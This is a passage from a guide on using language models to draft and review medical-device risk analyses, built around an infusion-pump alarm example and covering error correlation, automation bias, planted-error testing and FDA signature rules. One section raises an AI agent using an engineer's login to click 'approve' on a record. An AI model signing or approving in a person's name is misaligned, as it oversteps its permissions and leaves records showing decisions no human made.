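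Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their votes contained about as much information as two independent votes, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of AI grader.

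Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. On one multiple-choice test, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Better models also make fewer errors, so a pair of them may still let fewer false rows through. None of these studies tested risk analyses, but in the pump case the models' errors could also be correlated because they read the same company documents.

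The team can expose some shared errors without an answer key by giving each model a claim and its opposite, such as "At 1 mL per hour, the alarm sounds within 15 minutes" and "At 1 mL per hour, the alarm takes longer than 15 minutes". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But if both models have read the old requirement, each will calculate 12 minutes, accept the first claim and reject the second, so their answers will be consistent but wrong. A simple program would catch this error by recalculating the delay from the current requirement.

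### A tool that checks its own hazard analysis

Tetteh and colleagues treated their drafting tool as a hazardous system and applied STPA to it. The hazards they found included made-up safety standards, unrecorded changes of model, and staff emailing reports that still fail checks. They used these hazards to derive 21 rules for what the tool writes and 8 for the software around it.

They tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke faults, such as fabricated citations and overconfident conclusions. The model answered each request three times under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 300 answers. Each answer was scored from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The average score was 1.03 without any rules and 1.85 with the 21 writing rules, and the share of fully safe results rose from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 1.05, so the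 improvement came from specific rules. The other eight rules had no measurable effect on the answers, which is unsurprising because they cover matters such as logging.

After the model has finished, eight automatic checks look for:

- control actions that the analysis skipped
- gaps in the four types of unsafe action
- entries without a confidence level and evidence
- cited standards that are not on a reference list
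- vague requirements, with words such as "adequate" or "timely"
- requirements that name nobody responsible
- overconfident words such as "certification-ready"
- a missing statement of the analysis's limits

If any check fails, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the check. The engineer can always open the working files to fix the problem.

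The large improvement is good evidence for giving a drafting tool specific instructions, which take little effort to write, but it doesn't show that the tool finds more hazards. Tetteh and colleagues wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers independently. The eight checks also mostly cover form, so a row with the wrong alarm delay, "high" confidence and a real standard could pass all of them.

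When a model's answer broke off partway, which happened eight times with DeepSeek-V3, the tool filled the gap with "not applicable" and logged the failure. If that happened to the pump's "alarm sounds too late" entry, a reviewer could mistake "not applicable" for a considered judgement. Filling the gap with "no answer from the model" would be clearer.

### Hundreds of thin rows

Systematic methods quickly produce many rows. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe actions and 320 accident scenarios. The number of rows also depends on the language model. For an infusion pump, Tetteh and colleagues got an average of 64 unsafe actions from Llama 3.3 and 207 from Claude Sonnet 4. If three specialists each spend five minutes on every row, review would take 16 person-hours for the Llama output and 52 for the Claude output.

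Many of these rows will lack detail. For example, "Alarm malfunction delays treatment; train users" gives no flow rate, cause or patient, but nothing in it is definitely wrong. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had people grade 50 generated unsafe actions, 39 were correct and useful, 5 were incorrect, and 6 were correct but useless. Reviewers can confidently delete an incorrect row, but they may leave a useless one in the file because it contains no clear error.

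Grouping rows that lead to the same hazardous situation is better than asking the tool for exactly 20 rows, because that limit might have excluded the opened clamp. A shut clamp, a kinked tube and a blocked filter can all appear as causes under one entry about the late alarm at low flow, so reviewers can assess the harm once instead of three times.

### A bad row and a repaired one

Even if the draft includes the opened clamp, the row for it may be too poor to use. These two illustrative rows concern the same event.

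| Part of the row | Bad row | Repaired row |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | Patient may receive extra drug after an occlusion | At 1 mL per hour, a nurse opens the clamp after the alarm, and 0.4 mL, 24 minutes' worth of a potent drug, runs into the patient at once |
| Requirement | Alarm requirement, version 6: 0.2 mL | Alarm requirement, version 7: 0.4 mL |
| Test evidence | Test report on alarm delay | None found; the report on alarm delay did not measure the released dose |
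| Assumption | None | The nurse opens the clamp before relieving the pressure in the tube |
| Severity and probability | Severity 5 out of 10; P1 is 1 in 10,000 | Blank, for the clinician and the complaints specialist; two complaints about shut clamps attached |
| Proposed control | Train users | The motor runs backwards briefly after an alarm to relieve the pressure; check that this does not draw blood into the line |
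| Flags | None | No test of the released dose; two of five runs omitted this row |

The bad row looks tidier because every column except the assumption and the flags has a definite entry. The outdated requirement halves the dose, but "0.2 mL" looks as reasonable as "0.4 mL" to anyone who doesn't check the version. The test report is real and concerns the right alarm, so a reviewer can't tell from its title that it doesn't support the row. The probability has no data or stated assumption behind it, so a reviewer can dispute only the number itself.

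Automatic checks could catch much of this. Software can detect the old version and the empty assumption field, and a support checker may detect that the test report contains no released dose. The proposed control is only a suggestion for the engineer to assess. No check can establish that the nurse opens the clamp first.

### Passing the draft on

The tool should put each flag beside the row it concerns and state the reason, such as "requirement superseded" or "no test at low flow". A single confidence score would hide these reasons. Reviewers still need to check rows without flags, because an error shared by the models produces no disagreement to flag. The tool should sort rows by possible harm rather than by number of flags, so that a well-formatted row about a lethal overdose doesn't end up on the last page.

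The team also needs a short record of documents the tool could not open, searches that returned nothing, and entries the model failed to complete. For the pump, this record would show that the search found no test of the alarm at 1 mL per hour. The quality specialist then holds back the whole package until the engineer, the clinician and the usability specialist have finished their own hazard lists.

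## Reviewing the draft: checking what is there and finding what is missing

Reviewers of an AI-drafted risk analysis need to check the rows the tool wrote and look for hazards that have no row. Siddique assumes, probably correctly, that reviewers spend most of their time on the existing rows, so each task needs its own time in the schedule.

The pump's specialists have finished their own hazard lists and now receive the draft.

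### Checking a row

The reviewer first opens each cited document at the cited passage. Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest rating the support as direct, partial, absent or contradictory. In the late-alarm row, the current requirement directly supports the 0.4 mL figure. The test report only partially supports the row, because it covers 100 mL per hour and the row concerns 1 mL per hour.

The engineer then asks what could stop each event in the sequence from leading to the next. The clamp stays shut, the motor keeps pushing, pressure builds, and the alarm sounds after 24 minutes. If the pump also had a sensor that detected stopped flow within a minute, the sequence would end there and the row would be wrong.

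The clinician rates the severity before seeing anyone else's rating and asks which patients the row covers. An adult may tolerate 24 minutes without the drug, while a newborn or a patient on a high dose may not. If the severity differs that much between patients, the clinician can ask for two rows.

Estimating a probability requires a count of events and a count of opportunities. Suppose the draft cites two complaints about shut clamps in a year with 300,000 low-flow infusions, and gives P1 as 1 in 150,000. The division is correct, but complaints undercount the events, because a nurse who finds a shut clamp usually opens it and carries on without complaining. The team's own estimate for P1 was 75 times higher, at 1 in 2,000.

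The reviewer checks that each risk control exists in the design and that a test showed it working in this situation. For example, the alarm threshold that falls with the flow rate may be in a requirement that no programmer has implemented yet, or it may be in the software but tested only at 100 mL per hour. In either case, the team can't yet count on it when judging the remaining risk.

The reviewer then decides what to do with the row:

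| Decision | When it fits | Pump example | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The row is correct and has support | The dose released by the opened clamp | "Bench test at 1 mL per hour released 0.4 mL" |
| Edit | The hazard is real but a detail is wrong or missing | The late-alarm row omits the flow rate | "Delay is dangerous only at low flow" |
| Merge | Two rows describe the same hazardous situation | A shut clamp and a kinked tube both delay the alarm | "Same situation; both causes kept" |
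| Split | One row covers two situations | "Blockage causes wrong dose" | "Too little drug during the blockage, too much after it" |
| Reject | The event can't happen on this device or lies outside the scope | "New threshold disables the air detector" | "Engineer confirmed that the two functions share no code" |

Gangopadhyay and colleagues want reviewers to give reasons for important decisions, especially rejected hazards, accepted controls and changed scores. This would still let a reviewer accept a hazard row without writing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. A review form that takes one click to accept a row and a paragraph to reject it creates the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

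For rows with serious harm, the company should therefore ask the reviewer for a short reason for accepting or rejecting the row. The reason should name something the reviewer looked at, such as the section of the requirement that gives 0.4 mL. A second specialist should also confirm any rejection of a serious row, because a wrongly rejected hazard will be missing from the final analysis, just like one nobody thought of.

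### Looking for what is missing

Reviewers can find hazards missing from a draft risk analysis by checking complaints and standards, or by having a specialist spend half an hour listing hazards. Rereading the draft yet again is unlikely to reveal them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That is a little too strong for a risk analysis, since even the specialist's list redoes only a small part of the work.

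A better approach is to replace "Is anything missing?" with many small yes-or-no questions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that check AI-written clinical notes, comparing their scores for intact notes with their scores for copies containing one change. When the change added or altered text, eight versions of the checker scored the flawed copy lower 79 to 94% of the time. When the change removed a fact, they did so only 50 to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

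Detection improved when the model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods found only 37% of the notes with omissions. People may have less trouble with omissions, as Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors. Still, working from a list takes little effort and gives the reviewer specific items to look for.

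| Start from | What to look for | What it could add for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| The specialists' own lists | Each hazard, with the conditions that make it dangerous | The clinician listed a sudden dose after a blockage, and the draft has no such row |
| Complaints and recalls | What happened to the patient, before and after the fault | A patient's blood pressure jumped just after a nurse cleared an alarm |
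| Use scenarios | Each thing a user does, and what follows if it happens late, twice or not at all | The nurse opens the clamp before relieving the pressure |
| ISO 14971 prompts | Kinds of hazard for which the draft has no convincing row | Pressure in the tube is stored energy |

The quality specialist compares the specialists' lists with the draft and marks each hazard as present, partly present or absent. Partial matches need care. Both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed when a removed fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Similarly, a pump draft may include the instruction "relieve pressure before opening the clamp", which could make the released dose seem covered even though no row assesses it.

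Complaint searches should use the words of nurses and patients as well as the company's fault codes, because a nurse who reports a sudden rise in blood pressure may not connect it with the clamp. FDA's public databases of adverse events and recalls add reports about competitors' pumps. These reports can show that something happens but not how often, since many events go unreported.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues' examples of use scenarios for an infusion pump include wrong dose entry, misleading alarms, time pressure, unusually sensitive patients and interaction with clinical workflows. The usability specialist can describe one task from beginning to end while the other reviewers interrupt with questions. For example, a nurse shuts the clamp to change a syringe, forgets to reopen it, hears the alarm 24 minutes later and opens the clamp. A reviewer then asks what happens to the fluid in the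 tube, and the group finds the row missing from the draft.

An annex to ISO 14971 gives examples of hazards in three groups: energy hazards, biological and chemical hazards, and performance-related hazards. Its companion guidance adds questions about the device, such as whether it delivers a substance to the patient. A team can go through both fairly quickly. But language models have probably learned these headings and can write a row for each, so a table with every heading filled does not show that anyone thought about them.

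Reviewers will disagree about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged the same 250 possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician accepted 141 of them, but both accepted only 71. A rule requiring both to agree would have discarded about half of the 141. For the pump, one qualified person's concern should be enough to bring a hazard up for discussion.

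### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and medical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two influential reviews. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people allocate their attention. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on clinical decision support and found that relying too much on automated advice can lead people to adopt wrong judgements.

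More recent experiments use advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's answers, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free answers.

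The comparison group had good AI advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help. A simulated study of 223 health professionals is more informative because it also measured their accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below that level.

Experience protects people from wrong AI suggestions to varying degrees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change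 how often the most experienced readers rated scans "unremarkable". That study had only nine readers.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an initial estimate before seeing the AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one, and in another 29 the AI led them to correct a mistake. Under time pressure, the harmful changes led to larger errors but were no more frequent. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers overturned a wrong first opinion more readily when it came from an AI than from a colleague.

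The choice of participants explains some of the variation in findings on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The effect was weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the clearest results came from online workers who had little reason to check carefully.

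No published trial seems to have tested people reviewing AI-drafted hazard analyses. Engineers and clinicians reviewing a pump draft are experts doing their own work, which should reduce the effect. But they can't know how many rows a hazard list should have, whereas a physician knows that each case has a diagnosis. Most of these experiments also tested visible wrong advice, so they are weak evidence about whether a reviewer who sees only sensible rows will notice that one is missing.

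In a more closely related task, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found that clinicians reviewing AI clinical summaries without assistance caught 50.4% of the omissions. The missing information was in the patient's record, but no document contains every hazard of a pump, so someone reviewing a pump's risk analysis without a separate list of hazards may well do worse.

### Remedies

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance in experiments cited by *Trusting the Tool* (2026), but it does not always improve the final result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a system based on GPT-4. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82%, and those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On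 the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

The AI scored 87% on its own, so following it was a good strategy for those cases. The result is a reason not to assume that people should always go first. But the trial did not test searches for missing items, and in a hazard analysis the team can also compare the separate list with the draft.

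Requiring reviewers to give written reasons has less direct support. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that accountability appears to affect automation bias, but there seems to be no trial of required reasons in risk analysis. The requirement is still worthwhile because it leaves evidence of what the reviewer checked, as long as reviewers don't paste the same sentence into every row.

Specific warnings look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of 72 physicians in which three of the six AI answers again contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each answer, averaged from three models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

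Any accuracy figure shown to reviewers has to be right. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) told an AI reviewer that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it actually did. Compared with when it was given the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. People may react differently, but a vendor's optimistic accuracy claim could plausibly have the same effect on them.

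A traffic light marks an existing row, so it can't flag a missing one. Bedi and colleagues instead used software to highlight source sentences that seemed important but were absent from the summary. The share of omissions that clinicians detected themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, or to 79.0% when omissions highlighted by the software were included. Review time did not increase. This was a preliminary study of 75 reviews. A pump maker could do the same by highlighting every complaint and requirement that no row cites.

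Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase it, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the sentence that gives 0.4 mL is therefore more likely to help than a paragraph explaining why the model is confident. Training is not enough either, since the planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of it.

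### Planting errors

The quality specialist can regularly repeat the removed-hazard exercise from tool validation to check reviewers. The specialist can add faulty rows as well as remove hazards, always working in a copy of the draft so that none of these errors ends up in the risk management file.

Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors. Their observed detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48 to 85% (using the Wilson formula, which suits small samples). If they find 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60 to 78%. A company can reach 100 planted errors by combining several exercises over a year, if its reviewers and methods stay much the same.

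The total can also hide a low detection rate for omissions. If 12 of the 20 errors were faults in rows and 8 were deleted rows, the reviewers might have found 11 of the 12 faults but only 3 of the 8 omissions. Their rate for omissions would be 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 69%. The company should report the two rates separately.

Tests that use easy errors make reviewers look better than they are. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, but those errors included spelling mistakes and confusion of left and right. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers and made the test harder after AI systems found the first batch too easily, partly by deleting information. The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and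 all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

The best source of planted errors is hazards that the company's earlier teams missed and someone later found through a complaint or a failed test. Even then, planted errors may differ from natural ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found errors in 14.6% of 800 consecutive real reports, a lower density than in its artificial test sets, and omission was the most common type. A reviewer who expects many planted errors may also search harder than usual.

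### Comparing two lists

The overlap between two separate hazard lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, based on how many fish in a second catch were marked in the first.

Suppose the specialists list 40 hazards, the tool lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The tool found 30 of the specialists' 40, or 75%. If it found 75% of all the pump's hazards, its 50 hazards imply a total of about 67:

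Estimated total = 40 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 67

The merged list contains 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 hazards, so about 7 would be missing from both. Chance alone could plausibly put the total anywhere from roughly 60 to 74.

The calculation assumes that a hazard's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists tend to include well-known hazards and omit obscure ones. Suppose the pump really has 100 hazards. Independent lists of 40 and 50 would share about 20, and the formula would correctly give 100. If both lists favor the same familiar hazards, the overlap could rise to 30. The formula would then give 67, and the team would think it had found 90% of the hazards when it had found 60%.

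The tool must make its list without access to the specialists' list. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Such copying would inflate the overlap between the two lists and make the analysis look nearly complete.

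The estimate can instead be too high if the quality specialist fails to recognise the same hazard described in different words, because the overlap then looks smaller than it is. False hazards on either list also distort the result. Shared blind spots are the most likely error, so the team should treat 67 as a probable minimum. It can use the number to justify more searching, but not to declare the search finished.

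### Signs of a hollow review

A review can produce a full set of signatures without anyone having checked much. The tool's logs and the edited draft often show signs of this:

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no edits | The reviewer changed 1 of 100 rows | The draft was good | Did this reviewer find the errors in the last planted test? |
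| Very little time | 100 rows in 20 minutes, or 12 seconds per row | The reviewer worked from a printed copy | Which source documents did the reviewer read? |
| Identical comments | "Reviewed, acceptable" on 90 rows | Many rows share one cause | Where does the source support a randomly chosen row? |
| No hazards added | None in five consecutive analyses | The team had already merged the specialists' lists | Did those lists exist before anyone opened the draft? |
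| Unopened sources | Nobody opened the report on alarm delay | The reviewer ran the test | What flow rates did the test cover? |

Editing habits vary too much for a single edit-rate threshold to show whether a review was careful. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined editing data for 960 AI-written notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with individual averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. A reviewer who changes 2% of a draft risk analysis for a pump may be careless or may have received a good draft, but if two reviewers edit the same draft at very different rates, it is worth discussing why.

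These signs lose their value if they become targets. If management requires every reviewer to add a hazard, reviewers will add trivial ones. A quality manager can use the signs to choose which reviews to repeat, and a second specialist can then independently check a few rows that cover serious harms.

### Matching effort to severity

Checking every row in depth can take longer than doing the analysis without AI. Suppose the draft analysis for a pump has 100 rows, 20 of which involve serious or critical harm, and the team would need 40 hours to do the analysis itself. Checking a row in depth takes three specialists 10 minutes each.

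| Work | Every row in depth | Depth according to severity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 serious rows | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80 other rows | 40 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes, at 2 minutes each |
| In-depth check of 10 of those 80 | Already included | 5 hours |
| Search for omissions | 7 hours 30 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| Total | 57 hours 30 minutes | About 25 hours |

Lijo gives a formula that supports this unequal treatment. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average and R minutes to fix, and causes c minutes of work if missed, checking saves time only when the share of faulty items is higher than κ ÷ (c − R). If κ is 5 and R is 10, the threshold for a minor row whose error would cause an hour of work is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. For a serious row whose error would cause 500 hours of recall work, it is about 0.017%, or one row in 6,000.

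If 5% of the rows are faulty, the model's recommended checking time is zero for the minor row and about 28 minutes for the serious one. The model assumes that each row has at most one important error, and it counts only working time, not injuries to patients. The result is therefore a reason for a company to spend more time on serious rows, but it does not justify ignoring the others.

The clinician should quickly rate the severity of every row before the team uses severity to set the depth of review. Otherwise, a dangerous hazard mislabeled "minor" would receive only two minutes of review. If the in-depth sample of 10 lower-severity rows reveals an important error, the team should check the rest of those rows. A clean sample makes widespread faults unlikely but does not rule out isolated ones.

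Reviewers should search for missing hazards just as thoroughly when the draft has few rows rated serious, because they can't know how severe a missing hazard is until someone finds it.

### Does review cancel the time saved?

Lijo describes two analysts who use AI for a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it in 6 minutes with both errors still in it, leaving someone else to deal with them.

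Measured time savings often look modest once they include review. Lijo cites OpenAI's claim that AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. In the GDPval paper, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed the output and redone the failures. GPT-5 is from 2025, and newer models should need fewer corrections, but reading and checking their work still takes time.

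Experience with AI-drafted replies to patients is similar. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts save about 20 seconds per message, but that reviewing them may offset the saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts, while the unused ones added to their reading. A risk analysis is much longer and more repetitive than a message, so a tool may save more time there, but generic rows also add to the reviewer's reading.

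Skipping the review is a poor way to save time. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

For the pump, reviewing by severity takes 25 hours instead of 40, which saves 15. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which hazards the team misses. If AI drafting led the team to miss one more serious hazard in every 50 analyses, the team would save 750 hours (15 × 50) for each additional miss. A recall of thousands of pumps could easily cost more than 750 hours of staff time, even before counting the injured patients. If the team can't spare 25 hours, it should ask the tool to group repetitive rows or draft a narrower part of the analysis before it cuts the search for omissions.

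## Signing off, keeping the record and approving changes

After the review, named people sign the risk analysis. Each signature needs a stated meaning. If five names appear under the word "approved", a later reader can't tell whether the clinician assessed the harm or only attended the meeting.

US law requires fewer signatures than many companies collect. FDA first proposed that everyone who approves any record must sign it, but dropped the idea after manufacturers objected. Where ISO 13485 requires approval, FDA still expects a signature and a date. One authorised person's signature could meet that requirement for the pump's risk analysis. The five signatures below are good practice, and the company must collect them if its risk management plan requires them.

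| Signature | What it means for the pump | When the signer should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The engineer did the analysis with the tool's help and can defend it | The engineer can't explain how the alarm delay depends on the flow rate |
| Technical reviewer | A second engineer checked the causes, controls and tests against the design | No test measured the alarm at low flow |
| Clinical reviewer | An intensive-care nurse or doctor checked the harms, the severity ratings and P2 | A row does not say which patients it covers |
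| Quality approver | The team followed its plan, competent people did the reviews, and the records are complete | A required review is missing |
| Management | The remaining risk is acceptable under limits the company set beforehand | The reviewers still disagree about a serious harm |

### Is the person who prompted the tool its author?

An engineer who runs a stress calculation on a computer is the author of that calculation, because the program applies a known method to the engineer's inputs. An engineer who prompts a language model to draft a risk analysis could also be its author, but the case is weaker because the model generates the list of hazards, and the engineer may not know why those hazards are on it.

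An engineer who prompts the AI is an author only if they also check the rows and can defend the ones that stay. If three specialists also wrote their own hazard lists, they are authors too, and the record should name them all.

The engineer who prompted the tool should not also be the independent reviewer. The old Part 820 required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the work under review. The current text does not explicitly require this. FDA says companies can choose their reviewers, but it also calls independent review an important contribution. The stronger reason for a second person is practical rather than legal, because an engineer who forgot to mention low-flow infusions in the prompt will probably forget them again when reviewing the draft.

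A company with only one engineer can hire another for a few hours. The clinician who wrote a separate hazard list can review the tool's rows, but someone else should check the rows that came from the clinician's own list.

### When Part 11 applies

Part 11 of Title 21 sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. In its software assurance guidance, FDA says that Part 11 generally applies to a document if Part 820 requires it and the company keeps it electronically. To decide whether Part 820 requires a document, a company should consider, among other things, whether it needs the document as evidence of a required validation.

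In FDA's examples, Part 11 would generally apply to documents showing that software reliably checks materials before production. It would not apply to routine activity logs that a program saves automatically at start-up if the company does not need them as evidence.

Part 11 therefore covers the pump's approved risk analysis and the drafting tool's validation record if they are electronic. It probably doesn't cover the raw draft or the prompts unless the company relies on them as evidence. If the company uses the tool's log to prove that the specialists finished their lists before anyone opened the draft, it should protect the log as carefully as a Part 11 record, because a log that anyone can edit is weak evidence.

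### Electronic signatures and audit trails

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines an electronic signature as symbols that an individual adopts as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten signature. Each signature must be unique to one individual, so neither a drafting tool nor a shared account such as "Risk team" can sign.

AI agents make this rule more important because they can operate other software using a person's login. If an engineer gives an agent her password and the agent clicks "approve", the record shows a decision she may never have made. Under Part 11, only the genuine owner may use a signature. An agent can fill in the form and send it to the signers, but it should work under its own account, without permission to sign.

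eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review, approval or responsibility. These details must also appear on screen and in printouts. The pump maker can use a more specific meaning, such as "clinical review of severity and P2".

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another document. An image of a signature pasted into a text file doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone can copy it into the next version. Signatures that aren't based on biometrics such as fingerprints need at least two components, usually a user name and a password. The company must also certify to FDA, in a letter signed by hand, that its electronic signatures are legally binding.

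An audit trail is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped history of every entry, change and deletion. New entries must not hide old ones. If the clinician changes a severity rating from "serious" to "critical", a later reader must be able to see both ratings, who made the change and when. A spreadsheet that people overwrite and save under the same name does not keep this history. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.

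These rules affect the choice of vendor. FDA expects a company to produce records stored elsewhere within one or two working days, so the pump maker needs a way to export its records quickly. If people outside the company control access to the system, Part 11 may also require extra protection, such as encryption.

Part 11 makes signatures harder to forge or deny, but a clinician can still comply with it without reading the draft before signing.

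### What to keep

The table separates the records that US rules require the pump maker to keep from those that are only prudent. The pump maker's own procedures may make a prudent record compulsory.

| Record | Compulsory or prudent | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Approved analysis, with signature and date | Compulsory | Shows what the company decided and who approved it |
| Reviewers' qualifications and training | Compulsory | Shows that the clinician was competent to assess P2 |
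| Validation of the drafting tool | Compulsory | Shows which version and use the company tested |
| Design changes after approval of the initial design inputs | Compulsory | Shows why the alarm threshold changed |
| Tool and model version behind this draft | Prudent | Identifies the affected analyses if the model has a recurring fault |
| Input documents and their versions | Prudent | Shows whether the tool read the current alarm requirement |
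| Raw draft | Prudent | Shows what people changed, rejected and added |
| Reviewers' decisions and reasons | Prudent | Lets a later team understand why a hazard is absent |
| Specialists' separate hazard lists, with times | Prudent | Shows that they worked before seeing the draft |
| Every prompt and answer | Usually unnecessary | May help to investigate an unusual error |

There is a reasonable case against keeping every prompt. In its guidance on software validation, FDA says records need no more evidence than necessary. FDA also does not expect companies to record every change they propose very early in a design. Many prompts are rough notes, which may contain patients' details, misunderstandings and ideas the engineer abandoned a minute later. Engineers who know the company will file every question may also stop asking naive ones, which sometimes reveal hazards.

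However, if the company keeps no prompts, it can't later find out whether the tool missed a hazard or nobody asked about it. A sensible compromise is to keep the prompt that produced the draft and any later prompt that led to a change in the analysis. The company can delete the rest on a schedule it wrote down beforehand. It should suspend deletion as soon as a serious complaint, inspection or lawsuit makes the prompts relevant, because deleting them then would look like hiding evidence and could amount to it.

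### Disclosing the use of AI

As of early December 2026, no device regulator or notified body seems to have published a rule requiring manufacturers to disclose AI drafting in their risk files. Team-NB's general instructions do not ask for it. Speakers on a May 2026 conference panel discussed who is responsible for AI errors in a submission, but Al-Faruque's report on the panel mentions no duty to disclose. An individual notified body can still ask about AI drafting, and the manufacturer must answer truthfully.

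Disclosure rules are further along in health technology assessment, which helps health systems decide which treatments to pay for. According to Becaris Publishing, EU guidance on joint clinical assessments requires companies to give each AI tool's name, version, date, developer and purpose. Under this guidance, they should also record their prompts and provide them on request. In England, organisations should reference their AI tools appropriately and report the risks they identified, according to NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*. Neither document applies to a device maker's risk file, but device regulators could adopt similar rules.

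A short disclosure in the pump's file of how the team used the tool is sensible, even though it may prompt extra questions. The engineers who know this may have left by the time an auditor or a new colleague reads the analysis.

### A model approval statement

The approval statement should let an outside reader understand how the team produced the analysis. In this example, the team has already added the control that lowers the alarm threshold at low flow.

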